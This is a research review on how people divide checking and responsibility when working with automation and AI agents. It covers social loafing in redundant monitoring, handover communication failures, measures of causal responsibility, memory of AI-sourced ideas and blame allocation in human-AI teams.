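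The automatic system made no mistakes in that experiment, so less checking had no consequences. In two later experiments in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the system did fail. People who shared the monitoring made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, the pairs did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) had found the same pattern with 46 participants, although in their experiment expecting feedback reduced the loafing without clearly eliminating it.

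The effect of feedback suggests that people relax partly because nobody can tell who did what. Often nobody can tell what a supervisor did, because platforms record an approval but, as Farrag and Saber found, not what the reviewer read. The agent's work can be identified from its log, but this would matter only if the agent behaved differently when it expected someone to read the log.

All three studies measured how much checking people did, and the chemical-plant study also asked participants about responsibility. Unsurprisingly, people with a partner were much less likely to say they were solely responsible for the monitoring. But they felt no less liable for it or motivated to do it well, and they rated their performance no differently, even though they did about a quarter less checking. The questionnaire allowed only four answers to each question, so it could have missed small differences.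 Still, people may check less without feeling less obliged to check.

Something similar may happen when people share the task of checking an AI's output. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) compared how students used language models for individual and team assignments. Among students who had used a model, the share who ran tests on its output fell from 59.5% on individual work to 20.5% in teams, and the share who did not verify it at all rose from 3.7% to 8.1%. The paper offers diffusion of responsibility as one plausible explanation. But team assignments may differ in other ways, and a team needs only one member to run the tests.

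### When someone has already checked

The chemical-plant partners worked at the same time, but in a handover to a supervisor, one party finishes before the other starts, and the second usually sees what the first has done. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied this arrangement with a machine going first. In the experiment, 42 students looked for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The experiment was partly designed to measure how hard people searched, so the researchers blurred the images except where a participant moved a small window over them, and recorded the area searched and the time spent.

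One group inspected boards for defects alone. The other inspected boards that a robot arm had supposedly checked and marked, although the researchers had scripted the marks. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment, then missed five in the last quarter. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups searched about the same area for about the same time, and they gave similar ratings of their effort, performance and how responsible they felt. The researchers suggest that people working after the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw.

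The second check was still valuable. The robot missed five of the 96 defects, and the people checking after it found 3.3 of those, so 1.7 got through, assuming that people kept the robot's correct marks. If they had searched as well as people working alone, only about 0.8 would have got through, so the loss of attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects. But the robot and the person together did far better than people working alone, who found only about 80% of all defects and missed around 19. These figures are imprecise because they depend on five defects and a small sample.

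This experiment measured how much checking was done, and included one question about felt responsibility, which is closer to how much checking was owed. It also shows that activity logs can't establish how closely someone paid attention. A supervisor could open every file, spend an hour on them and honestly report a thorough review, and the log would support that report even if the supervisor had paid little attention.

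Working second does not always lead to loafing. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for the letter E. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks. Neither the first nor the second inspectors searched less than people working alone. Together, a first and a second inspector found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two people working independently who each found 40% would together find about 64%, so the pairs did slightly better than expected.

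In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a highly reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors, who knew someone would see their marks. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not significantly different from either group. When the marks stopped in the last quarter, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, and the pairs again did much better than people working alone. Cymek suggests that loafing may be more likely when people have several tasks at once, as participants did in the chemical plant. A supervisor who reviews an agent's work between other jobs may be closer to that situation.

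The partner's reliability also affects how carefully people check. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the reviewer was less reliable. People sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner.

Egocentric bias and loafing can work against each other. A supervisor who overrates their own share because they overlook the agent's checks has little reason to leave checks to the agent, and may check too much. A supervisor who thinks "I tested most of it, and the agent will have tested the rest" overrates both their own checking and the agent's, and is more likely to check too little.

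### What each side expects of the other

People can also expect too much because they overestimate how well they have explained the task. *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) studied first-year doctors handing over patients at a children's hospital in Chicago. In 52 interviews covering 72 patients, outgoing doctors predicted what the incoming doctor would list as the important information about each patient, and incoming doctors gave their actual lists. The outgoing doctor failed to convey the most important piece of information 60% of the time, despite believing they had conveyed it.

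Both doctors could consult the written handover during the interviews, and both rated their communication highly. The conditions were also better than in many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the doctors talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a dedicated room, supervised by more experienced colleagues. To-do items reached the incoming doctor 65% of the time, compared with 38% for items that were simply things to know.

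Chang and colleagues measured what the sender believed the receiver had understood, which is closest to the checking one party expects of the other. They did not measure checking. But the same mistake could easily lead to a missed check in the payroll office. If the supervisor mentions that the staff contract changed in March, they may expect the agent to compare the program with the new contract. If the agent has not connected the change to the program, it has no reason to make that comparison, and neither does the supervisor, who expects the agent to do it.

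Sometimes each side expects the other to act. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures*, a review of how hospitals communicate test results, describes a study in which clinicians followed up abnormal results less often when two of them received the alert than when only one did. The review attributes this to each clinician believing the other would follow up. The study was observational, so the results that went to two clinicians may have differed in other ways. Follow-up was better when the radiologist also telephoned.

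A stronger sense of duty does not necessarily lead to more checking. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people selected job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some were told that the system could make errors, some were told that they were responsible for the decision, and others received only general information. The warning about errors lowered what people expected of the system and led them to verify more, but the reminder of responsibility had no clear effect. So a supervisor who accepts 60% of the duty may not do 60% of the work, and the duplicated checks in the table may never take place.

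### Asking both sides after the same handover

Each of these studies covers one or two of the three quantities. Researchers would have to measure all three on both sides of the same handover to find out whether a person and an agent overrate their shares, and whether that leaves checks undone.

Researchers could use the payroll task and log every command and test that either party ran and every document that either party opened. Afterwards, they would give the supervisor and the agent the same list of 20 checks, which each would answer without seeing the other's answers. For each check, they would ask "Did you run it?", "Was it yours to run?" and "Do you believe the other side ran it?" They would also ask each party what percentage of the checking it did, what percentage it was responsible for and what percentage it expected the other side to do.

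The list is necessary because percentages cannot show both parties overrating their own work and each other's at the same time. A supervisor who claims 60% of the checking must leave 40% for the agent. If the agent also claims 60%, their estimates of each other's shares add up to only 80%. Answers about particular checks don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can show both errors at once.

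The sum test can also miss inflated claims. In the first row of the table, the agent ran eight of the 14 checks, or 57%. If the two parties knew each other's claims, the agent would calculate its share as 12 of the 21 claims, which is also 57%, and the supervisor would get the correct 43%. Their shares would total 100%, and only a comparison with the log would reveal that seven of the 21 claims were false.

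The shares can total more than 100% even when nobody claims a check they didn't run. Suppose the supervisor correctly remembers running six checks but notices only four of the agent's eight. The supervisor will claim 60% of the checking, and the agent, if it answers accurately, will claim 57%. The total is 117%, although each party's list of its own checks matches the log. This kind of egocentric bias comes from overlooking a partner's work, and by itself it would not cause any check to be skipped.

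| Finding | Claims compared with 100% | Claims compared with the log |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | Shares of checking done total more than 100% on average over many handovers | At least one party's share is higher than its logged share |
| Diffusion | Shares of checking done can have any total; shares of checking owed may fall below 100% | Some checks are missing, each side expected the other to run them, and they are missing less often when a party works alone |
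| Neither | Shares of checking done and owed each total about 100% | Claims and expectations match the log, and both sides know about any missing checks |

To identify diffusion, researchers would need a comparison group in which the supervisor or the agent does the same task with no second checker. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a check was missing because the parties relied on each other or because they ran out of time. A supervisor who runs fewer checks than they would alone may have divided the work successfully rather than loafed, for example by leaving 14 checks to an agent that runs all 14.

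The comparison would show whether the agent runs fewer checks when its instructions mention a human reviewer. That would be better evidence than the agent's answer about what it expected, which it might give only because someone asked.

The researchers should also plant a few known errors in the program, since the circuit-board experiment suggests that a person can leave a log of a complete search without having paid attention. If supervisors open every file but find fewer of the planted errors when they know an agent has already tested the program, their checking is less effective even though the log looks the same.

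## Do people overrate their own contribution when the partner is a machine?

In some respects they do, but there is less evidence for this than with human partners. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to ask people who shared a task with a machine what percentage of it they did, then compare their answers with the true shares. Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024) proposed something close to it in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?* They built a simulated self-driving car to test their ideas about why users overestimate their own contribution and underestimate the automation's. Their abstract describes this bias as a known tendency, but they had not yet run the experiment, and no results seem to have appeared since.

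Other studies address narrower questions, such as how much weight people give their own judgment when a machine advises them, or whether they remember which ideas were theirs.

### How much of a decision is the person's own?

Researchers need to measure a person's contribution before they can say that the person overrates it. For decisions a person makes with a machine's advice, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use the measure of causal responsibility from their ResQu model. This measure depends on how well the machine's advice predicts the person's decision.

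Suppose a reviewer accepts or rejects a series of items after seeing a system's recommendation on each. If X is the reviewer's decision and Y is the recommendation, then

causal responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of the decision. It measures, in bits, the uncertainty of an outsider who knows how often the reviewer accepts items but nothing else. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider also knows the recommendation. The ratio is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the recommendation does not remove. It is 0 if the recommendation always settles the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated. (The paper also writes the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is a slip. The correct expansion is H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about both together minus the uncertainty about the recommendation.)

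If the reviewer accepts half of all items, H(X) is exactly one bit. Suppose the system also recommends accepting half of them, and the reviewer follows it 90% of the time, whichever way it points. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the reviewer's causal responsibility is about 47%. If the reviewer follows the system 99% of the time, it falls to about 8%. It may seem odd that someone who overrules one recommendation in ten gets nearly half of the responsibility. But the outsider cannot tell in advance which recommendation the reviewer will overrule, so every decision remains somewhat uncertain.

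This figure does not measure how much checking the reviewer did. A reviewer who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets 100%. One who spends an hour on each item and finds that the system was right 99% of the time gets 8%, the same as one who approves nearly everything without reading it.

The value can be zero even for a competent worker. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy where a sensor alerts the control-room operator when a milk container is empty, and the operator then starts an automatic wash. Together, the sensors on the dairy's 30 containers produce about one false alert a month, so 99.975% of alerts are true. An operator who remembers filling a container recently can climb up and look inside, but if it is empty, the delay costs about 750 shekels. Washing a container that still holds milk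 costs about 5,040 shekels.

The operators estimated that they could tell whether a container is empty about 90% of the time. When an operator believes an alert is false, it is still 99.8% likely to be true. In that case, going to look has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, while starting the wash has an expected cost of about 11. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which leaves the operator with no causal responsibility, although their duties have not changed.

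The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it gives little information about any one of them. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) aims to develop measures for a single past event, which would suit a single handover better.

### Giving one's own judgment too much weight

Douer and Meyer tried the measure on 60 students, who played a quality inspector in a factory. Each item appeared on screen as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green square showed an automatic system's classification, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

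The lengths overlapped a lot for half of the students, which made them weak judges, and less for the other half, who were strong judges. Every student worked with two systems in turn, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly. On their own, the weak judges were about as capable as the 69% system, and the strong judges about as capable as the 87% system.

In the table below, the optimal value is the causal responsibility of someone who combines their own view with the system's in the way that earns the most points. The measured value comes from the students' actual decisions. The last column gives their average rating of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

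| Student | System | Optimal | Measured | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak judge | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong judge | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong judge | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Three of the four measured values are fairly close to the optimum. The exception is the weak judges with the accurate system, who took 46% of the responsibility when the optimum was 12%. They distinguished defective items from intact ones less well than the system did alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the colour of the square. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own abilities compared with the system's.

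A second experiment, with 30 students who were all weak judges, gave nearly the same result, with a measured responsibility of 43% against an optimal 12%. These students also worked with a system that was just as good at telling the items apart but flagged them far more readily. It caught almost every defect but also flagged 65% of the intact items, which made its warnings much less useful. The students rightly relied more on themselves, and their measured responsibility was 85% against an optimal 73%.

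So people can overrate their judgment when a machine advises them. But the 46% measures how much the students actually influenced the decisions, not how much they claimed to, and their influence made the decisions worse. A payroll supervisor who made the same mistake would overrule correct work by the agent, which is a different problem from remembering checks that never took place.

### Could the experiments have detected overclaiming?

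The self-ratings come closer to showing how much people thought they had contributed. Students rated their agreement with three statements: that they had used the system's indications, that they had relied on these more than on their own abilities, and that they could have done about as well without the system. Across the six conditions of the two experiments, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with their measured responsibility. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their own contribution "quite accurately".

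This comparison could not have detected a general tendency to overclaim. The ratings run from 1 to 7 and the measured values are percentages, so Douer and Meyer normalised both before comparing them. The usual ways of normalising remove differences in overall level and spread, including any amount by which everybody overrated themselves. If every student had given a rating one point higher, the normalised ratings and the correlation would have been the same.

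In the second experiment, students correctly gave themselves a higher rating with the cautious system (4.2) than with the other one (2.3). The normalised ratings were also identical to the normalised measured values, but this adds no further evidence of accuracy. There were only two conditions, and with two averages on each side, the usual normalisation methods give identical results whenever the same condition is higher on both.

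Converting the ratings to percentages also proves little, because somebody who marks 5 out of 7 on a scale of agreement is not claiming two thirds of the work. With 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, the four ratings in the table become 55%, 25%, 65% and 48%. Each is 12 to 22 points lower than the measured value, which would suggest that the students underclaimed if the ratings were shares of the work.

The ratings show that people notice when a machine is doing more of the work, but they seem to judge this mainly by how good they think the machine is. In Douer and Meyer's statistical analysis, the students' opinion of the system explained their self-ratings better than their measured contribution did. A supervisor who overrates an agent may therefore claim only a small share of the checking after doing most of it.

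### Users and onlookers

The students also rated how responsible another person would be when using the same system, and in every condition of the first experiment they rated that person higher than themselves. With the accurate system, for example, weak judges gave another person 4.3 and themselves 2.5. Douer and Meyer describe the two sets of ratings as similar once normalised. Douer and colleagues, apparently describing the same laboratory work, report that participants systematically tended to attribute more responsibility to another person than to themselves.

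If so, that would be the reverse of egocentric bias. But the statement about the other person was that a human "remains responsible" when the system helps, and students may well have read it as being about duty, not contribution.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) provides a better comparison. Participants worked in pairs, with one making decisions using an automated system while the other watched. Users and observers gave similar assessments of the system's capabilities and the user's contribution. They differed over bad outcomes, which users tended to attribute to the system more than to their own limitations. Observers made too little allowance for the system's capabilities when they judged the user's responsibility.

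The dairy employees disagreed in a similar way, though there were only five of them. They considered a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the case had little responsibility, while the shift supervisor and two managers held that operator fully responsible.

Users who blame the machine for failures would claim less responsibility for a bad outcome than egocentric bias predicts. This would not necessarily contradict *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, in which people took more responsibility for a mistake when their partner was an AI than when it was a human. People could blame a machine for most of a failure and still blame a human partner for more.

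### Creative professionals who say they are in charge

The systems in these experiments only made recommendations. Current AI systems also write the text or produce the image, so a person has much more to overlook. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used an AI interviewer to ask 1,250 professionals how they work with AI. According to The Decoder, 65% described AI's role as augmentation, in which person and machine work together, and 35% as automation, in which the AI handles tasks directly. Anthropic's earlier analysis of how people actually used Claude found a nearly even split, with 47% in one category and 49% in the other.

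This may mean that people overestimate how involved they are. But the two figures come from different samples, and someone who mostly collaborates with an AI may also hand it many small tasks.

The interviews included 125 with creative professionals, such as novelists, photographers and musicians. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026) noticed that some of these professionals described handing over much of the work and then insisted that they were fully in charge. The researchers hypothesised that most creative professionals underestimate the AI's contribution, and tested this in three ways.

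First, the researchers broke the interviews into short grammatical units, such as "I make decision" and "I use AI", and labelled the common ones as human or AI agency. AI agency was prominent when people described their creative process, but human agency was more prominent again when they described who drove the decisions. Second, the researchers used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a phrase as a list of numbers, to check whether each phrase was closer to the human or the AI examples. This produced a broadly similar pattern.

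The interviewer's questions could have produced this pattern without any self-deception, because people naturally talk about AI when asked about it. One question was how AI fits into the person's creative process, and another was who or what was driving the creative decisions. The labelling also counts "I use AI" as AI agency, though a person who uses a tool has not necessarily given up any control. Vintar and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling reduces a more complicated process to two options.

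The third method came closer to measuring shares. Nine creative professionals read the interviews in their own field and rated the AI's contribution to ideation, meaning the path from the first idea to the finished work, and to authorship. They did not see the part in which the interviewee said who was in charge. After Vintar and colleagues dropped five unsuitable interviews, the ratings averaged 32 for ideation and 24 for authorship. A quarter of the interviews received 40 or more for authorship.

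If these ratings are right, someone who claims to have done everything is overclaiming by a quarter to a third. But the interviewees did not give percentages, and someone who left most of the execution to an AI can still truthfully say "I make all the decisions." One photographer had a client who wanted red tape and an embroidered heart added to a picture of a dress. An AI tool made the edits in 15 minutes, which would have taken a couple of hours by hand. The judge gave the AI 90 for both ideation and authorship. The photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions most of the time, and explained that the pictures had to match the real garments.

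This is hard to call self-deception. The client supplied the idea, the AI carried it out, and the photographer decided when the result was good enough. Rating the AI 90 for ideation arguably gives it credit that belongs to the client. The photographer is claiming credit for direction and checking, which the judge may hardly have counted.

The ratings are also uncertain because each field had only one judge. Most of the judges found the task difficult, and they interpreted it in different ways. The design judge rated the AI's authorship at zero throughout, reasoning that an AI cannot legally be an author. Vintar and colleagues say that their results "weakly support" the hypothesis, which is a fair assessment and more cautious than their subtitle, *Exposing human self-deception in creative human-AI collaboration*.

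### Whose idea was it?

A memory test can compare people's claims with a record of where each idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, 184 people came up with ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. When they used the chatbot for ideas, they had to paste its text, so those ideas came from the AI. About a week later, they saw their sentences again and said whether they had produced each idea, and each sentence, on their own or with AI support.

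| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People usually remembered an AI's idea as their own when they had put it into words themselves. They also made the opposite mistake, giving the AI credit for the idea about a third of the time when they had thought of it and the AI had written the sentence.

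For ideas, these errors add up to a net overclaim of roughly ten percentage points. The four combinations were about equally common, so about half of the ideas were the participants' own, but the rates in the table imply that participants claimed about 60% of all the ideas. For sentences, the same calculation gives almost exactly 50%, so participants did not overclaim on average.

The difference probably arises partly from how people guess when they have forgotten the source. A statistical model of the answers suggests that, when guessing, participants attributed 43% of ideas but 60% of sentences to the AI. Many participants said they judged by style, such as tone or grammar, which can reveal that an AI wrote a sentence. An idea of one to three words has little style to judge by, especially once a person has rewritten it.

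Something similar could happen with checking. A supervisor who runs a test that the agent suggested may later remember having thought of it. The supervisor would then overestimate their share of the planning, though this mistake would not lead them to believe that someone had run a test when nobody had. Researchers have not yet studied people's memory for checks in this way.

People may also give a machine less credit than they would give a person for the same help. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) describes users who did not feel that they owned AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews research on writing with AI and reports that participants were more likely to claim authorship of texts an AI had helped with than of texts a person had helped with. This is the most direct evidence that overclaiming might be worse with a machine.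 However, bylines partly follow convention, so someone who leaves an AI off may still know how much it wrote.

### Do people's claims follow what they did?

When people rely more on an AI, they generally feel that less of the result is theirs. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write a short argumentative essay with a chatbot. The researchers compared each final essay with the chatbot's text, leaving out anything the writer had supplied first, and asked the writers to rate how much they felt like the author on a seven-point scale.

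Before each new message to the chatbot, the writers rated how confident they were that they could complete the essay alone. The 83 people whose confidence fell during the task took more of the chatbot's wording and ideas than the 171 whose confidence held steady, and they felt less like authors. Another 33 people who lost confidence and then regained it also felt less like authors than the steady group, although their use of the chatbot's text did not differ significantly. Feelings of authorship may therefore depend on confidence as well as on who wrote what, though a group of 33 is too small to be sure.

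*Who Shaped What?* (2026) found a similar adjustment in image editing. Of 20 participants, 14 rated their own creative contribution lower when the AI suggested the edits than when they started the edits themselves, and four rated it higher. One participant added yellow boots, a colour inspired by a yellow dress the AI had produced. The participant still considered the decision to add the boots their own, though people could reasonably disagree about how to divide the credit.

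Neither study can show whether people claimed too much. Text overlap and a seven-point rating have no common unit, and the image editors' ratings could all have been too high while still changing in the right direction. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), another study of writing, came closer by asking people to rate both their own contribution and the AI's. But it used separate agreement scales, so someone could strongly agree that they and the AI had each contributed to the core ideas without claiming that the two shares added up to more than 100%.

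A person's logged share of the work also depends on what the log counts. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examined people who edited AI drafts of audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on the screen. A person can leave every word of a draft alone and still change when the narration plays or record it in their own voice. The study therefore measures contribution separately for text, timing, type of playback and voice. If a log counted only words, some of these people would appear to overclaim even though they had done a lot of the work.

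Similarly, comparing an agent's program with the final version would give no credit to a supervisor who read the whole program and found nothing to change.

### When people give the machine too much credit

Some evidence from programming suggests that people underrate their own contribution. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) discusses a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked on code they knew well, with and without the AI tools of early 2025. They were about 19% slower with the tools but believed they were about 20% faster. They lost much of that time reviewing the AI's output and fitting it into their own code.

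The programmers seem to have underestimated how much time reviewing took, even though it was their own work and should have been easy to remember. This fits poorly with a simple theory of egocentric bias. However, the programmers in the trial estimated speed, not their share of the work. A programmer could believe that the AI saved time and also claim to have done nearly all of the work.

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR ran a larger trial with 2026 tools but could not get a reliable estimate, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. METR thinks the newer tools probably speed developers up. We do not know whether developers now judge the effect more accurately.

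*Evolving with AI* (2026) compared activity logs from programmers' editing software with answers to a survey. In the logs, people who used AI typed and deleted significantly more than people who did not. In the survey, 43.5% of respondents thought they edited code more often than before, while 50% saw no change. Some of those who saw no change may have been doing extra work without noticing. But the logs compare users with non-users, and early adopters may have been unusually active programmers before they started using AI.

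Both results concern the kind of work that a supervisor does after a handover. People may easily remember writing a program as a contribution, while reading, correcting and fitting in somebody else's program may feel more like the effort of using a tool. If so, a supervisor could overclaim the ideas behind a change and underclaim the time spent checking it. A single question about their share of the work would combine these errors, which could offset each other and make the answer look accurate.

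## Whom do people hold responsible when a human-AI team makes a mistake?

People usually hold a human worker more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI than when it is another human. But they tend to blame themselves less than they blame others, and they blame the human less when the AI has done more of the work. These judgments are about blame and don't show how much checking people think anyone did.

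### Who is to blame for a bad loan?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence, from four online experiments with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that compared loan applications with documents such as payslips and decided how much to lend. The second member was an AI system for some participants and a human colleague for others. Participants then read that the team had made a mistake, such as treating some applicants unfairly because of their background. An audit had held the team responsible, but the scenario did not indicate which member was at fault.

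Some participants imagined being the human employee, while others judged another person in that position. Both groups moved a slider to divide responsibility between the employee and the AI. The table gives the employee's average share out of 100.

| Study | Employee | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | Another person | 64.6 | 51.4 |
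| 2, minor harm | Another person | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | Another person | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The employee's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner in every comparison. In Study 2, the team had either falsified a client's financial information, which led to a loan the client could not afford, or put the wrong file numbers on some applications. The severity of the harm made no significant difference.

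Participants disagreed a lot about how to divide responsibility. In Study 1, the standard deviation was 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a human one. Placing the slider completely at random would have given about 29. Many people with an AI partner must therefore have placed the slider near one end, taking nearly all of the responsibility or giving nearly all of it to the AI, so the average of 47.8 does not mean that most of them split it about equally.

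### Why an AI partner might increase the human's share

Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people see an AI as having little autonomy. We usually blame people less if they had little freedom to act otherwise, as when an employee follows orders. An AI works within instructions and limits that people have set, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision.

In Study 2, participants also rated which team member had more freedom to plan the work and make decisions. The employee scored about 71 out of 100 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a human colleague. Participants held the employee 12.2 points more responsible when the partner was an AI. In a statistical model, the difference in perceived freedom accounted for 5.3 of those points.

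Even that figure is uncertain, because participants rated autonomy just after they had assigned responsibility, using the same kind of slider. Someone who had blamed the employee may have rated the employee as freer in order to be consistent. A more convincing study would vary the AI's autonomy directly, for example by telling some participants that the AI could approve loans alone and others that it could only recommend them.

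The researchers also tested two other explanations, but the results supported neither. One was that workers who feel that AI threatens their worth might take responsibility for mistakes to show that they still matter. In Study 3, however, people with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened accepted less responsibility. The other was that people see AI as having weaker mental abilities, such as telling right from wrong and making plans. Participants in Study 4 did rate the AI lower than a human colleague on these abilities, but their ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

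Another possible cause is the wording of the questions. Studies 2 to 4 averaged three sliders, one of which asked who should take most of the punishment. Some participants may have moved that slider towards the employee only because a bank can discipline an employee but can hardly punish an AI system. Study 1 asked only about responsibility and found the smallest difference, 7 points. But it still found a difference, and the gap between 7 points and the 10 points in Studies 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

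### Do people accept too much responsibility?

These experiments cannot show whether participants accepted too much or too little responsibility, because the scenarios were imaginary and there was no fact about who made the mistake. The paper treats an equal split as the rational response, since participants had no reason to blame one member more than the other. That is sensible for two human colleagues with the same job, but less obvious for a person and an AI, because Porter and colleagues hold that an AI can have tasks but no moral duties. If the slider measured moral blame, then on their view the employee might deserve all of it, in which case every group accepted too little.

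Even if 50 were the right answer, people with an AI partner accepted slightly too little responsibility in Study 1 and somewhat too much in Studies 3 and 4. We also cannot apply the sum test to these results, because one slider divides the responsibility between both members, so the shares always add up to 100.

We can apply a rough version of the test to the human pairs. Both colleagues had the same role, so unbiased participants would accept 50% of the responsibility on average. In the three studies, participants accepted an average of 40.8%, 48.5% and 45.3%. Two such colleagues would together accept about 82%, 97% and 91%, leaving the rest unclaimed. Ross and Sicoly found the reverse, overclaiming, when they asked spouses who caused their arguments. An AI partner seems to raise the share people accept from somewhat less than half to around half or a little more.

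The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses and planned analyses (publicly record them beforehand), so it is harder to rule out that they chose the analyses that worked best. But they have published their data, and the same result in four separate samples is unlikely to be a fluke. The finding that people accept more responsibility when their partner is an AI therefore looks fairly solid, at least for imagined mistakes at a bank.

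### Do people use the AI as an excuse?

Dong and Bocian (2023) seem to have found the opposite in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*. They conclude from three preregistered experiments with 1,259 participants that people shift responsibility to an AI for their own misdeeds but not for other people's.

In the first experiment, participants imagined that either they or someone called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. The owner chose an "assertive" driving mode, and the car hit a pedestrian. Participants judged the owner on scales from −50, the harshest judgment, to 50. On average, they gave themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0, a small difference. They also rated the car's agency, for example how well it could sense its surroundings, at 3.9 out of 7 when it was theirs and 3.5 when it was Alex's. The paper uses this rating as a stand-in for the car's responsibility, although someone can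 think a car senses its surroundings well without blaming it for a crash.

The second experiment gave a clearer result. Some participants judged a person who had consulted Delphi, an AI system that offers moral advice, and then kept $8 of $10 and given a stranger $2. When Delphi had called this split ethical, participants rated themselves −11.6 and another person −20.8 (lower is harsher). When Delphi had called it unethical, they rated themselves −18.2 and another person −12.9. People therefore excused themselves more than others only when the AI had approved of what they did. But nobody rated Delphi's responsibility, so the conclusion that people shifted some of their own responsibility to the AI is inferred from how they judged the human.

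Dong and Bocian acknowledge that none of the three experiments included a human partner or adviser for comparison. Study 4 at the bank did include one. The next table shows the share that participants assigned to the partner, using the same results as before.

| Employee | Share given to an AI partner | Share given to a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 44.4 | 54.7 |
| Another person, called Jo | 35.9 | 44.9 |
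| Difference | 8.5 | 9.8 |

Participants gave the AI more of the responsibility when judging themselves than when judging Jo, but they shifted about as much onto a human colleague. Psychologists call this pattern the actor-observer asymmetry, the tendency to blame circumstances for our own failures but blame other people for theirs. In Douer and Meyer's study, users and observers of an automated system disagreed in a similar way. People may simply use whatever excuse is available, whether a machine or a colleague.

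The two papers are compatible. People accept more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one, but less than they would assign to someone else in their place.

### When the AI only advises, or does most of the work

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied an AI with a much smaller role than the bank's AI, which shared the whole task with the employee. In their main study, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could warn of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility separately, on scales from −100 to 100.

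After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points above the active assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, participants held the active assistant about as responsible as the driver, so they gave it much more credit than blame. This may be because the assistant had done its job in both cases by giving the warning.

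A follow-up with 194 people described the same crash without mentioning AI. In this version, an active warning system made no significant difference to either rating in the main analysis. The driver's average rating was still 17 points lower with the active system, so people may excuse the driver a little even when the warning is an ordinary one. The evidence that people hold the AI itself responsible is stronger, although participants in the main study also described it as a tool.

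Separate ratings have an advantage over the bank's slider, where each point given to the AI is taken from the human. After the crash, the assistant's responsibility rating rose more than the driver's fell. People can hold an AI partly responsible without excusing the human to the same extent.

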